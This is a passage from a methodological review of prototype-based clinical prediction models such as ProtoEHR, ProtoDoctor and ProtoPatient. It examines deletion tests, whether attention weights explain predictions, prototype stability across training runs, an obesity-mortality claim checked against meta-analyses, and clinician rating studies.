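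The two scores are hard to compare because there are 201 drugs but only 25 diagnosis groups, and broad categories overlap more easily. If each visit had 20 drugs and five diagnosis groups, all picked at random, the expected scores would be about 0.05 for drugs and 0.12 for diagnosis groups, even though nothing carried over between visits. Comparing visits from different patients would show how much overlap to expect without carry-over.

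It is also unclear why carry-over should increase the weight of visit-level prototypes. These prototypes represent typical visits that the model learned from all patients. A patient's own earlier visits affect the prediction through the Transformer, before the fusion step. If a patient's diagnoses hardly change, the prediction might even depend less on typical visits.

A stronger test could compare patients within one task. If Cai and colleagues are right, patients whose diagnoses overlap more between visits should have a higher visit-level weight when the model predicts phenotypes. Researchers could write down this prediction, choose an analysis method using half of the test patients, and run it once on the other half. With about 10,300 test patients in MIMIC-IV, this would give thousands of comparisons instead of one.

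## Testing whether the weights drive the prediction

In a deletion test, researchers remove a prototype from the trained model's calculation and measure how much the prediction changes. This gives more direct evidence than a trend with length of stay, which can't show which prototypes matter for a patient's prediction.

If ProtoEHR's fusion step uses the stored prototypes, the weights together determine its prediction, but the prototypes with the largest weights don't necessarily have the largest effects. Cai and colleagues do not report testing how deleting individual prototypes changes the prediction.

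### How to run a deletion test

The following steps would test ProtoEHR's patient-level prototypes:

1. Run the trained model on a patient and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. In the fusion step, set the importance weight of one prototype to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights at that level by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Recalculate the level weights and the prediction, and note the new probability of the original class.
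5. Restore the prototype and repeat the test with each of the others.
6. Delete the prototypes one after another without restoring them, starting with the largest weight.
7. Do the same in at least ten random orders and average the results.

The comparison with random orders is necessary because deleting almost any prototype will change the prediction a little. If deleting the prototypes with the largest weights changes it no more than deleting random ones, the weights are a poor guide to which prototypes influence the prediction most.

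The test needs little computation because only the fusion step and the final layer have to run again. Deleting each of 16 prototypes once for about 10,300 test patients takes about 165,000 short calculations.

ProtoEHR uses its prototypes in two steps, first during infusion, where they alter the patient's vector, and later during fusion. Deleting a prototype only from the fusion step tests the weight that the heat maps show, while deleting it from both steps tests its full effect in the model. The two results may differ.

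### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually summarise deletion tests with two measures. P stands for the probability of the class that the full model predicts, and k is the number of top-ranked prototypes:

comprehensiveness(k) = P(all prototypes) − P(all except the top k)

sufficiency(k) = P(all prototypes) − P(only the top k)

If the ranking is good, comprehensiveness is high because removing the top prototypes changes the prediction greatly. Sufficiency is close to zero because the top prototypes alone nearly reproduce the original prediction.

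Suppose a model has four prototypes at a single level and predicts either a long or a short stay. For an invented patient, the score for a long stay is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.15 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) = 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76.

| Prototype | Weight | Coefficient for a long stay | Probability without it | Probability with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
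| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.15 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | −2 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

Prototype A has the largest weight. Keeping only A lowers the predicted probability of a long stay from 0.76 to 0.73, a sufficiency of 0.03, which looks excellent. But deleting A raises the probability to 0.79, so its comprehensiveness is −0.03. Deleting one prototype at random changes the probability by 0.07 on average, more than deleting A does. Prototype B matters most but has only the second-largest weight.

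Deleting A and B together lowers the probability to 0.22, so comprehensiveness is 0.54 for k = 2. The average of comprehensiveness over several values of k is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For k = 1 and k = 2, the AOPC is 0.26.

A short formula explains why A has so little effect. If the level weights stay fixed, deleting a prototype lowers the score by:

level weight × a / (1 − a) × (c − m)

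Here a is the prototype's importance weight, c is its coefficient, and m is the average coefficient at that level, weighted by the patient's importance weights. For A, this gives 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 × (1 − 1.15) = −0.15. A's coefficient is close to m, so the other prototypes replace it almost perfectly.

The factor a / (1 − a) also biases deletion tests towards large weights. It is 1.63 for a weight of 0.62 and 0.22 for a weight of 0.18, so it is more than seven times as large for a weight only 3.4 times as large. Part of this difference comes from rescaling, since deleting a weight of 0.62 multiplies all the others by 2.6. The resulting mixture may be unlike any the model produced in training. A useful second version of the test replaces the weight with its average across all patients instead of zero.

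#### Prototypes that can replace each other

Deleting prototypes one at a time can hide the importance of redundant ones. Suppose two identical prototypes each have a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 3, and the remaining weight of 0.4 goes to prototypes with a coefficient of 0. The score is 1.8. Deleting one of the pair lowers the score by only 0.51, because rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the other's weight to 0.43. Deleting both lowers the score by 1.8. Researchers should therefore also delete groups of prototypes whose weights rise and fall together across patients.

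### The dispute over attention as explanation

ProtoEHR's importance weights are attention weights, and researchers have debated since 2019 whether such weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of importance. They also often found very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

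In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith used deletion tests much like the one above. They set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and counted how many deletions it took to change the model's decision. Deleting weights in an order that used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, often changed the decision sooner than deleting them in order of attention alone.

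Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each prediction, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They proposed stricter tests, including a comparison with a model whose attention weights are all equal. If that model is just as accurate, the task doesn't need learned attention weights, so they can't explain much.

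This comparison would reveal little about ProtoEHR because equal importance weights at all three levels would give every patient the same prediction, so the model would be bound to fail. Testing how well the weights rank the prototypes would be more useful.

### Two clinical studies from 2026

#### Attention combined with gradients

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV. They used three models, two of them with attention layers, on three prediction tasks: death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). For each pair of model and task, they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases. They scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and included a random ranking as a control.

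The attention method, named Chefer after its inventor, works only on the two models with attention, so it was tested on six pairs. It beat the random ranking in all six and each of the other methods in at least four. Its results were strong except on one model's predictions of length of stay. That model was right in 24% of cases, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two, so there was less of a working prediction to explain.

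Three of the six methods did worse than the random ranking at least twice. One of them, DeepLIFT, did worse three times, always on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that other parts of the model compensate when one part changes, as the twin prototype does in the example above.

They conclude that attention is a faithful and efficient basis for explanation "when leveraged properly". The condition matters because Chefer multiplies the attention weights by gradients before combining them. The comparison did not include attention weights on their own, which the ProtoEHR heat maps show.

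#### Attention on its own

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested five prediction models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The models used the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than seven days. The researchers compared methods for ranking the events in a patient's record, such as a single blood pressure reading, and included the models' own attention weights as one of the methods. They then replaced each top-ranked event with the patient's nearest other value of the same measurement.

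The results below are for one model's predictions of length of stay on MIMIC-III. TI-SAE is the researchers' own method, a sparse autoencoder that describes each prediction using a shared dictionary of clinical concepts. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a neutral record and the real one, and TimeSHAP tests many combinations of events.

| Ranking method | Change after replacing the top 10% | Change after replacing the top 50% | AOPC | Change when keeping only the top 10% |
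|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| Attention | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

Replacing the half of the events with the most attention changed the prediction far more than replacing a random half. By this measure, called comprehensiveness, attention contains information about what the model uses, though Integrated Gradients contains more. Attention did worse than random selection on sufficiency, which tests whether the selected events alone can reproduce the prediction. Keeping only the 10% of events with the most attention moved the prediction by 0.047, compared with 0.034 for a random 10%. A developer who reported only comprehensiveness would miss this failure.

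For predicting length of stay on MIMIC-IV, the AOPC was 0.015 for attention, 0.029 for Integrated Gradients and 0.032 for TI-SAE. But when the same type of model predicted death on MIMIC-III, attention did better than Integrated Gradients (0.100 against 0.086). A good result for mortality therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for length of stay.

#### Why the verdicts differ

The main reason is probably that the two groups tested different things and called both attention. An attention weight shows how much of an item enters the mixture, and the gradient adds information about how that item affects the output. The same correction is possible in ProtoEHR. If the level weights stay fixed, multiplying a prototype's importance weight by the gradient of the score gives its signed contribution. A deletion test should therefore rank the prototypes once by weight and once by signed contribution,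 and compare both with the random order.

The way of deleting events also matters. Yeo and colleagues tried three ways and averaged the AOPC over all tasks and both databases. For the type of model in the table, the results were:

| What happens to an event | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with the patient's nearest value | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| Replaced with the typical value for all patients | 0.085 | 0.100 |
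| Removed entirely | 0.191 | 0.112 |

Attention performs best only when the test removes the event completely. It may be better at finding events whose presence matters than events whose exact value matters. ProtoEHR's deletion test could similarly replace a weight with either zero or an average weight, so researchers should report results for both.

The models, inputs and scoring formulas differed too, and neither group tested prototypes. In the closest experiment, Yeo and colleagues deleted concepts from TI-SAE's dictionary for 500 patients. A separately trained component had ranked the concepts by their importance to the prediction of death. Deleting the top 26 shifted the predicted risk by 0.170, while deleting 26 of the selected concepts in random order shifted it by 0.099. The difference supports the ranking, but the first figure would be misleading alone because random deletions produced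 a shift more than half as large.

### How rarely researchers test prototypes

In their survey of medical imaging, Le and colleagues examined 101 core studies in detail. Twenty-six offered explanations based on image parts or whole cases, and only four of these tested whether the explanations were faithful. One checked only whether a prototype responds to the image region it highlights. The other three checked only whether the prediction changes, for example after switching prototypes off or removing parts of a scan, most important first. The share of studies that test faithfulness could be different for models that use only health records.

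Van Aken and colleagues are among the developers who have tested their own health record model. Their model, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses from admission notes. They gradually masked the words it highlights and measured how quickly its performance fell. They limited the test to sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia because it took a lot of computation. They compared ProtoPatient's highlights with those from four post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. For all three diagnoses, performance fell most steeply when they masked the words ProtoPatient itself had highlighted.

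They attribute this to ProtoPatient's structure, in which the decision depends directly on the highlighted words. However, they ran the post-hoc methods on a different model, PubMedBERT. ProtoPatient might be more sensitive to missing words, in which case its performance would fall faster with any reasonable ranking of the words. Running the post-hoc methods on ProtoPatient itself would separate explanation quality from model sensitivity.

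The test also covers only the link between the words and the prediction. It doesn't show that the prototypical patient on the doctor's screen influenced the prediction, and the model doesn't use that patient in its calculations.

### What ProtoEHR's ablation shows

Cai and colleagues did remove whole components of ProtoEHR and measure its accuracy, a procedure known as an ablation. The results for MIMIC-IV are below, with the standard deviations they report:

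| Version | Mortality, AUPRC | Length of stay, AUROC | Length of stay, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 17.0 ± 3.3 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 0.5 |
| Without code-level prototypes | 16.1 ± 3.6 | 82.5 ± 0.2 | 30.2 ± 0.5 |
| Without visit-level prototypes | 13.5 ± 2.7 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 30.3 ± 0.5 |
| Without patient-level prototypes | 13.6 ± 2.8 | 83.0 ± 0.2 | 30.6 ± 0.5 |
| Without the fusion module | 14.0 ± 2.6 | 83.0 ± 0.2 | 30.9 ± 0.5 |

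The paper describes the fall in mortality AUPRC from 17.0 to 13.6 as a 20% decrease and as evidence that patient-level prototypes help. But the difference of 3.4 is about as large as the standard deviation of either score. If the two errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(3.3² + 2.8²) = 4.3. The errors are probably not independent, because both versions made predictions for the same patients, so the real uncertainty could be smaller. A paired bootstrap would measure it by repeatedly drawing a random sample of test patients, scoring both versions on that sample and recording the difference.

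For length of stay, removing the patient-level prototypes lowers AUROC by only 0.2 points and F1 by 1.3 points, the smallest drops of the three levels. Yet Cai and colleagues published and interpreted the codes for these prototypes. Removing the code-level prototypes causes the largest drops, and the paper doesn't list the codes for those.

The result for the fusion module is more striking because this module produces the importance weights. A version without it produces no importance weights, but its AUROC is still 83.0. Accurate predictions of length of stay therefore hardly depend on having these explanations. This does not mean that the full model ignores its weights, since all its information about a patient has to pass through them.

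The two findings are compatible because an ablation compares different models. Cai and colleagues don't state that they retrained each version, but they almost certainly did, since a final layer trained on fused vectors would probably perform much worse if it received something else. During retraining, the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the missing one. The ablation therefore shows whether a component is necessary for accuracy, but it doesn't show what the component does in the full model.

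An ablation also removes all the prototypes of a level at once, from both infusion and fusion, so it can't separate the effect of prototype 0 from that of prototype 13. And it measures accuracy across all patients instead of the change in one patient's prediction. If deleting a prototype made 1,000 correct predictions wrong and 1,000 wrong ones correct, accuracy would stay the same even though the predictions for 2,000 patients had changed.

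### Whether the same prototypes appear again

A prototype that passes a deletion test may still not reappear when the model is retrained. The standard deviations in the table don't measure variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the test results. Van Aken and colleagues, by contrast, trained each model three times from different random starts and reported the average accuracy.

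Comparing ProtoPatient's prototypes across runs is easy, because each belongs to a named diagnosis. In ProtoEHR, the numbers are arbitrary, and prototype 0 in one run may correspond to prototype 7 in another. Comparing the vectors directly doesn't help either, since each run develops its own internal space. But researchers can match prototypes by the patients to whom they respond:

1. Train the model at least five times with the same data and settings but different random starts.
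2. Calculate the importance weights of the same patients in every run.
3. For each pair of runs, correlate the weights of every prototype in one run with those of every prototype in the other.
4. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.
5. Measure how well the matched prototypes agree on a second group of patients, because choosing the best matches inflates the correlations in the first group.

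The fourth step requires looking at all the prototypes together. Suppose the correlations between two runs are as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Matching the most similar pair first links A with X. This leaves B with Y, at a correlation of only 0.20, and the total is 1.70. Linking A with Y and B with X instead raises the total to 2.25 and gives every prototype a reasonable partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the matching with the highest total for any number of prototypes.

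Prototype weights from different runs can correlate even when the prototypes represent different things, because any accurate model will probably have prototypes whose weights rise with length of stay. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlations separately within each length-of-stay class.

Agreement between code lists is not enough, because concepts with similar lists can respond differently to the same patients. Yeo and colleagues trained TI-SAE three times on the same prediction model and matched its concepts across runs. In 77% of the matched pairs, the two concepts shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. But the strengths of their responses to the same patients had a correlation of only 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random pairs. Similarly, two runs of ProtoEHR could each produce a prototype with heart surgery codes but give it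 high weights for partly different patients.

#### Comparing hospitals

The simpler of two ways to test prototypes at a second hospital is to apply the original model to the new patients and repeat the deletion test. The prototypes are the same, so they need no matching, but their weights and effects may change.

Yeo and colleagues ran a similar test across time, applying a model and a dictionary trained on MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. The model predicted death equally well, and the AOPC of TI-SAE fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.130. But 440 of the 1,280 concepts were not selected for any of the new patients, compared with 26 in the original data. Both databases come from the same hospital, so the change could be larger elsewhere.

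The other way is to train a separate model at each hospital. Matching the prototypes then requires translating the codes into a common vocabulary and running both models on the same patients. If records can't leave a hospital, the hospitals can exchange the trained models instead.

#### What disagreement would mean

If two runs make the same predictions with different prototypes, the data support more than one way of grouping the patients. Each set of weights may be faithful to its own model, but a prototype labelled "heart surgery" would then describe a group found in one training run rather than a stable type of patient. If a hospital retrained its model every year, its explanations could change even when its predictions stayed the same.

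Some apparent disagreement between runs comes from matching prototypes one to one. One run may have a single prototype for heart surgery, while another has separate ones for bypass and valve operations. Neither of these would match the single prototype very well, but the sum of their weights might. It makes sense to check such combinations before concluding that a prototype has disappeared.

If two runs make different predictions for the same patient, the model is too unstable for that patient, and no explanation of a single run can fix this.

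Prototypes from different hospitals can also differ because the patients, treatments or coding habits differ. To separate these causes from chance, researchers need several training runs at each hospital. If prototypes from two hospitals differ no more than prototypes from two runs at the same hospital, researchers have no reason to look for a clinical explanation.

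## Checking prototypes against published evidence and clinicians' judgement

A prototype can pass a deletion test, reappear in every training run and still link a condition to an outcome in a way that contradicts medical knowledge. Developers have looked for such contradictions in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developers interpret the codes themselves | ProtoEHR | They already know the result they want to explain |
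| The developers cite medical literature | ProtoDoctor's obesity example | They choose which papers to cite |
| Clinicians rate the explanations | ProtoPatient | Nobody knows how a meaningless explanation would have scored |
| Raters judge explanations and controls without knowing which is which | ProtoSSL | The result depends on the choice of controls |

Cai and colleagues relied on the weakest check and report no ratings by clinicians.

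### Why almost any list of codes seems to make sense

Cai and colleagues based their interpretation on three of the ten codes in each published list, and three suitable codes are easy to find. If a reader looking for signs of severe illness could count 40% of all codes as such signs, a random list of ten codes would contain at least three of them 83% of the time. The 40% is invented, but many codes are vague enough to support more than one interpretation.

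Prototype 13's weight falls as stays get longer, but its codes would also have seemed reasonable if its weight had risen. Alcohol withdrawal can require days of monitoring, and a chest X-ray, a CT scan and "other diagnostic procedures" could mean that doctors struggled to find the cause of the chest pain. It would be harder to explain a link between prototype 0 and short stays, because few patients go home within a day or two of open-heart surgery. Prototype 0's link with long stays is therefore more informative than prototype 13's link with short ones, though also less surprising.

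Citing literature doesn't solve this problem if researchers have published results in both directions, because the developers can then find support for whatever the model has learned.

### Checking the claim about obesity

Li and colleagues make a claim in their ProtoDoctor paper that is a good one to check, because it is specific and they cite a source for it. For the patient who died, the adjustment for an obese cohort had raised the predicted risk from 79.99% to 99.51%. Li and colleagues call obesity a widely recognised risk factor for death in intensive care and cite a 2009 meta-analysis.

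That meta-analysis does not support the claim. It covers 22 studies with 88,051 patients, and its pooled results show no higher risk of death among obese patients than among those of normal weight. Deaths in intensive care did not differ significantly, and the risk of death in hospital was 24% lower among obese patients. That lower risk is uncertain because the results varied widely between studies and the pooled figures don't account for how ill the patients were.

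Later meta-analyses also found lower mortality among obese patients. *Is body mass index associated with outcomes of mechanically ventilated adult patients* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined 23 studies of patients on ventilators. *Association of body mass index with mortality of sepsis or septic shock* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table compares obese patients with those of normal weight. A ratio below 1 means that mortality was lower among obese patients.

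| Source | Patients | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis cited for ProtoDoctor | All intensive care | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.59 to 0.92) |
| Zhao and colleagues | On a ventilator | Death in intensive care | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.93) |
| Bai and colleagues | Any sepsis | Death within about 30 days | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.82) |
| Bai and colleagues | Severe sepsis or septic shock | Death within about 30 days | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.91) |

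The first ratio compares risks and the others compare odds, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

The Boston hospital that supplied ProtoDoctor's data shows the same pattern. Among 16,812 adults in its intensive care units between 2001 and 2008, 10.4% of obese patients died in hospital, compared with 14.6% of patients of normal weight. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, obese patients had 26% lower odds of dying within 30 days. ProtoDoctor learned from patients admitted to the same hospital between 2001 and 2012, so an unusual local population is unlikely to explain its result.

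More recent studies also found this pattern. Deng and Zhao (2025), in *Association between body mass index and long-term all-cause mortality*, studied 19,089 patients without cancer from MIMIC-IV and found lower mortality among overweight and obese patients up to a year later. *Impact of obesity on all-cause and cause-specific mortality* reports that patients of normal weight had a higher risk of death than obese patients in a large group of intensive care units, and the result hardly changed when deaths in the first 48 hours were excluded.

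#### Exceptions and possible biases

The pattern has exceptions. Bai and colleagues found no significant difference for patients with a body mass index (BMI) of 40 or more, for patients aged 50 or under, or in the three studies that followed patients forward in time. They also found signs of publication bias, so studies with certain results may be missing from the literature.

In *The obesity conundrum in sepsis*, Ng and Eikermann (2017) warn that such studies can't prove that obesity protects patients. Hospitals may, for example, admit obese patients to intensive care when they are less ill than other patients. This warning matters less for checking ProtoDoctor, which only has to predict who will die, than for a doctor who wants to know what obesity does to the body. If obese patients in intensive care die less often, whatever the reason, there should be a good explanation for why a model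 treats obesity as a sign of danger.

#### What could still justify the adjustment

ProtoDoctor's prediction may be right even though the general claim about obesity is wrong. The model adjusts the risk of each clinical course separately, and the patient's measurements resembled those of someone with failing circulation, breathing and consciousness. Obesity could be harmful in that situation even if it isn't on average.

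The label "obesity" may also be wrong. Each cohort prototype is one training patient, described by ethnicity, sex, age, height and weight. Li and colleagues singled out weight, but the model could have raised the predicted risk because of another trait, such as the patient's age. A quarter of the 16,812 Boston patients also had no recorded height, so whether a cohort looks obese can depend on how developers fill in missing heights.

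The size of the adjustment is another reason for doubt. It multiplies the odds of death by about 50, whereas one of the studies that did find obesity harmful reported about twice the risk. However, 79.99% is the model's result without any cohort adjustment, and a patient of normal weight would have their own adjustment. To measure the effect of weight, researchers should change only the patient's weight and run the model again. They should also check how many of the patients in this cohort with a predicted risk above 99% died, because one patient who died as predicted isn't enough evidence.

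A literature check of this kind has five parts:

1. State the claim precisely, including the patients, the comparison, the outcome and the direction.
2. Read the cited source and check that it supports the claim.
3. Look for later reviews, including ones that contradict it.
4. Find the studies whose patients most resemble those in the example.
5. Compare the size of the published effect with the size of the model's adjustment.

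Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which six studies found higher mortality among obese patients after adjusting for other risks, and four found lower mortality. If ProtoDoctor had lowered the risk for the obese cohort, they could just as easily have cited the "obesity paradox", the usual name for the better survival of obese patients.

Genton Graf et al. (2025) report in *Obesity is associated with lower 30-day mortality in critically ill patients* that, among over 5,400 patients, those with a higher BMI died less often but stayed longer. The importance weight of an obesity prototype in ProtoEHR could therefore rise with length of stay, and calling that prototype "severe illness" would be misleading.

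### Forty intensive care experts judge ProtoDoctor

Li and colleagues also ran a larger study with experts than most developers do. They recruited 40 intensive care experts from an emergency department in China, 32 with medical degrees and eight with PhDs. The experts averaged 15.5 years of intensive care experience, and each took part in a 20-minute interview with two surveys.

#### Comparison with a rival model

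For the first survey, Li and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to review explanations from either ProtoDoctor or ProtoryNet, another prototype model. ProtoryNet represents a patient as a sequence of typical states, one for each hour, while ProtoDoctor matches the whole 48 hours to a typical clinical course. The experts reviewed two patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, one who died and one who survived.

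They then rated the explanations from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely") on five questions: how reasonable the reasoning was, how trustworthy it was, whether it was clinically meaningful, whether the prototypes were useful, and whether they agreed with medical guidelines. ProtoDoctor scored higher than ProtoryNet on all five, averaging 2.75 against 1.55 for reasonableness and 2.65 against 1.30 for trustworthiness.

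Random assignment makes it unlikely that ProtoDoctor had the more generous raters. Each expert saw only one model, so they couldn't compare the two and favour the new one. The gap of more than one point on a scale of four is large.

But the two models differ in what they show as well as in what they have learned. Experts criticised the rival's explanations because a sequence of typical states was not enough to judge a patient's risk of death. They may have preferred ProtoDoctor's format, with its complete curves and personal risk adjustment, whatever the prototypes contained. Showing some experts ProtoDoctor's usual display with a different patient's prototypes would separate the effect of the format from that of the prototypes. If the ratings stayed at about 2.7, the experts would be responding to the format.

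The survey had no group that saw a prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell how much trust the explanations added. It also left out wrong predictions, although ProtoDoctor makes many. The model's AUPRC is 0.54, so only about half of the patients it flags die, averaged over alarm thresholds. A convincing explanation for a false alarm could do harm, and the survey did not measure how convincing the explanations for wrong predictions are.

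#### Statements and their opposites

In the second survey, the experts rated their agreement with statements that Li and colleagues had derived from the model's risk adjustments, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). One randomly chosen group read two original statements, and the other read versions with the opposite meaning.

| Patients | Original statement | Average | Reversed statement | Average |
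|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, with low blood pressure, rapid breathing and a high need for oxygen | A high BMI means a higher risk of death than a normal BMI | 3.65 | A high BMI means a lower risk | 2.25 |
| In a deep coma, with high systolic and low diastolic blood pressure | Older age means a higher risk of death | 4.15 | Older age means a lower risk | 1.90 |

The reversed statements are a good control for people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey says, especially if it sounds technical. An expert without this tendency who gives a statement a 4 should give its opposite a 2, so the two averages should add up to about 6. A general tendency to agree would push the total above 6. The totals here are 5.90 and 6.05, so the experts seem to have responded to the content.

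The control can't make up for the small number of statements. ProtoDoctor has 1,000 adjustments, from 50 clinical courses and 20 cohorts, but the experts judged statements about two patterns among them. If the developers chose these two because they made sense, the high ratings are unsurprising. A model that raised or lowered risks at random would get the direction of both right a quarter of the time. A random sample of 20 or 30 adjustments would be a much better test.

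The statement about age is also too easy to agree with. Most doctors would expect older patients in a coma to be more likely to die, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Because the statements give only the direction of each adjustment, the experts did not judge whether any adjustment was far too large.

The statement about BMI shows that experts can agree with something that the published evidence doesn't support. Li and colleagues defend it by citing *Obesity and critical care nutrition* (Dickerson, Andromalos and colleagues, 2022). Patients with septic shock are a closer match to those in the statement, because they have dangerously low blood pressure. In the pooled studies of severe sepsis and septic shock, obese patients had 21% lower odds of death. This evidence doesn't disprove the statement, because the patients are not identical. The experts may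 have relied on the well-known harms of obesity in the general population. Their average rating of 3.65 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "strongly agree".

### Two doctors judge ProtoPatient

Van Aken and colleagues asked two doctors, a specialist and a resident, to review ProtoPatient's output for 20 randomly chosen patient letters. The doctors identified 23 main diagnoses, then looked at the prototypical patient the model displayed for each. In 21 cases, this patient showed typical signs of the disease. In 17 cases, the doctors found the patient helpful for making a diagnosis.

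At least four prototypical patients were therefore typical but not helpful. The unhelpful ones included patients with very rare conditions and patients who differed strongly from the person in the letter. With only 23 cases, the share of helpful patients could plausibly be between 54% and 87%.

The evaluation also didn't compare ProtoPatient's prototypical patients with other patients who had the same diagnosis. The model has one prototype for each diagnosis, so its prototypical patient for pneumonia will probably have pneumonia, but many other patients with pneumonia would show typical signs too. Mixing in randomly chosen patients with the same diagnosis would have shown whether the model picks better examples than random selection.

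The doctors then judged the words that the model had highlighted for all 203 diagnoses in the letters. Van Aken and colleagues included wrong predictions and reported them separately, which makes this part of the study especially useful:

| Model's prediction | Diagnoses | Highlighted words mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 78 (89%) |
| False alarm | 71 | 50 (70%) |
| Missed diagnosis | 44 | 22 (50%) |

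For 70% of the false alarms, the doctors found the highlighted words mostly relevant. A reader who trusted predictions because their explanations made sense would have accepted many of these false alarms.

Some of these explanations may have been reasonable, because a patient can have risk factors for a disease without getting it. Obesity is a risk factor for type 2 diabetes, for example, but many obese people don't have the disease. Van Aken and colleagues also point out that hospital staff don't always record very common conditions, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct predictions. In either case, relevant words are weak evidence that a prediction is right.

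The highlights also left out important words for 17 of the 88 correct predictions and 13 of the 71 false alarms. Less relevant highlights were often punctuation or words such as "the", mainly for common conditions such as hypertension and anaemia.

The main results give a single answer for each item and don't show how often the two doctors agreed. If the specialist found 20 prototypical patients helpful and the resident found 14, the average would also be 17, but we would interpret the result very differently.

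### Medical students compare two kinds of prototypes

The blinded study in *ProtoSSL* used a better control. The seven final-year medical students reviewed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) and judged prototypes from two versions of a model. One version learned its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and only later matched them to diagnoses, while the other learned them directly from ECGs with diagnoses. Both show parts of real ECGs, so format is a less likely explanation for any difference in the students' judgements than it is in the comparison between ProtoDoctor and its rival.

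The students preferred the prototypes and explanations from the version that started without labels. This is useful for developers, who might expect prototypes learned for a specific diagnosis to be better examples of it. But comparing two trained models only shows which is better. Testing whether either is good would require including randomly selected ECGs with the same diagnosis in the comparison. Experienced cardiologists might also judge the prototypes differently from students.

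*ProtoSSL* mentions another user study, in which people found an image model's prototypes significantly harder to interpret when several classes shared them than when each class had its own. All ten length-of-stay classes in ProtoEHR share every prototype, so clinicians may find its prototypes harder to interpret than those of ProtoPatient.

### A blinded test for ProtoEHR

Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies in one test of ProtoEHR's 16 patient-level prototypes:

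1. **Write down the predictions and the analysis.** Before anyone looks at the trends, the researchers record which questions they will ask, how they will analyse the answers and which result would count as a failure.
2. **Prepare the real lists.** Each list contains the ten most enriched codes of one prototype, without its number or its weights.
3. **Add two kinds of decoys.** For 16 random lists, replace every code on a real list with another of the same type and similar frequency. For another 16, rank the patients by their match with a random vector and list the enriched codes of the top 300.
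4. **Recruit clinicians who did not work on the model.** Tell them that some lists are decoys, but not how many, and show the 48 lists in a different random order to each person.
5. **Ask for a judgement and a prediction.** For each list, the clinicians say whether they see a clear clinical theme, name it, and predict whether the patients had long or short stays.
6. **Show individual patients as well.** Half of the model's predictions should be wrong, and the clinicians should not know which. Some patients should come with their own prototypes, some with another patient's and some with no explanation.
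7. **Publish every list and every answer.** This includes the prototypes in which nobody recognised a theme.

Decoy lists of random codes show how readily clinicians find a theme where there is none. If clinicians rate the decoy lists from random vectors as highly as the real ones, training has not made the prototypes more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the model's internal space.

#### Interpreting the results

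A high score for the real lists means little without a comparison to the random decoy lists. Suppose that most clinicians see a clear theme in 13 of the 16 real lists and 8 of the 16 decoys. A gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The researchers could get a clearer result by adding ProtoEHR's visit-level and code-level prototypes or prototypes from other training runs.

The predictions about length of stay are easier to score. If clinicians only guessed, the majority would be right for 12 or more of 16 prototypes less than 4% of the time, and right for both prototypes with published codes 25% of the time. The clinicians should also do better on the real lists than on the lists from random vectors, because a code for major surgery suggests a long stay in either kind of list.

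Researchers also need to report how far the clinicians agree with each other. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because people who say "yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

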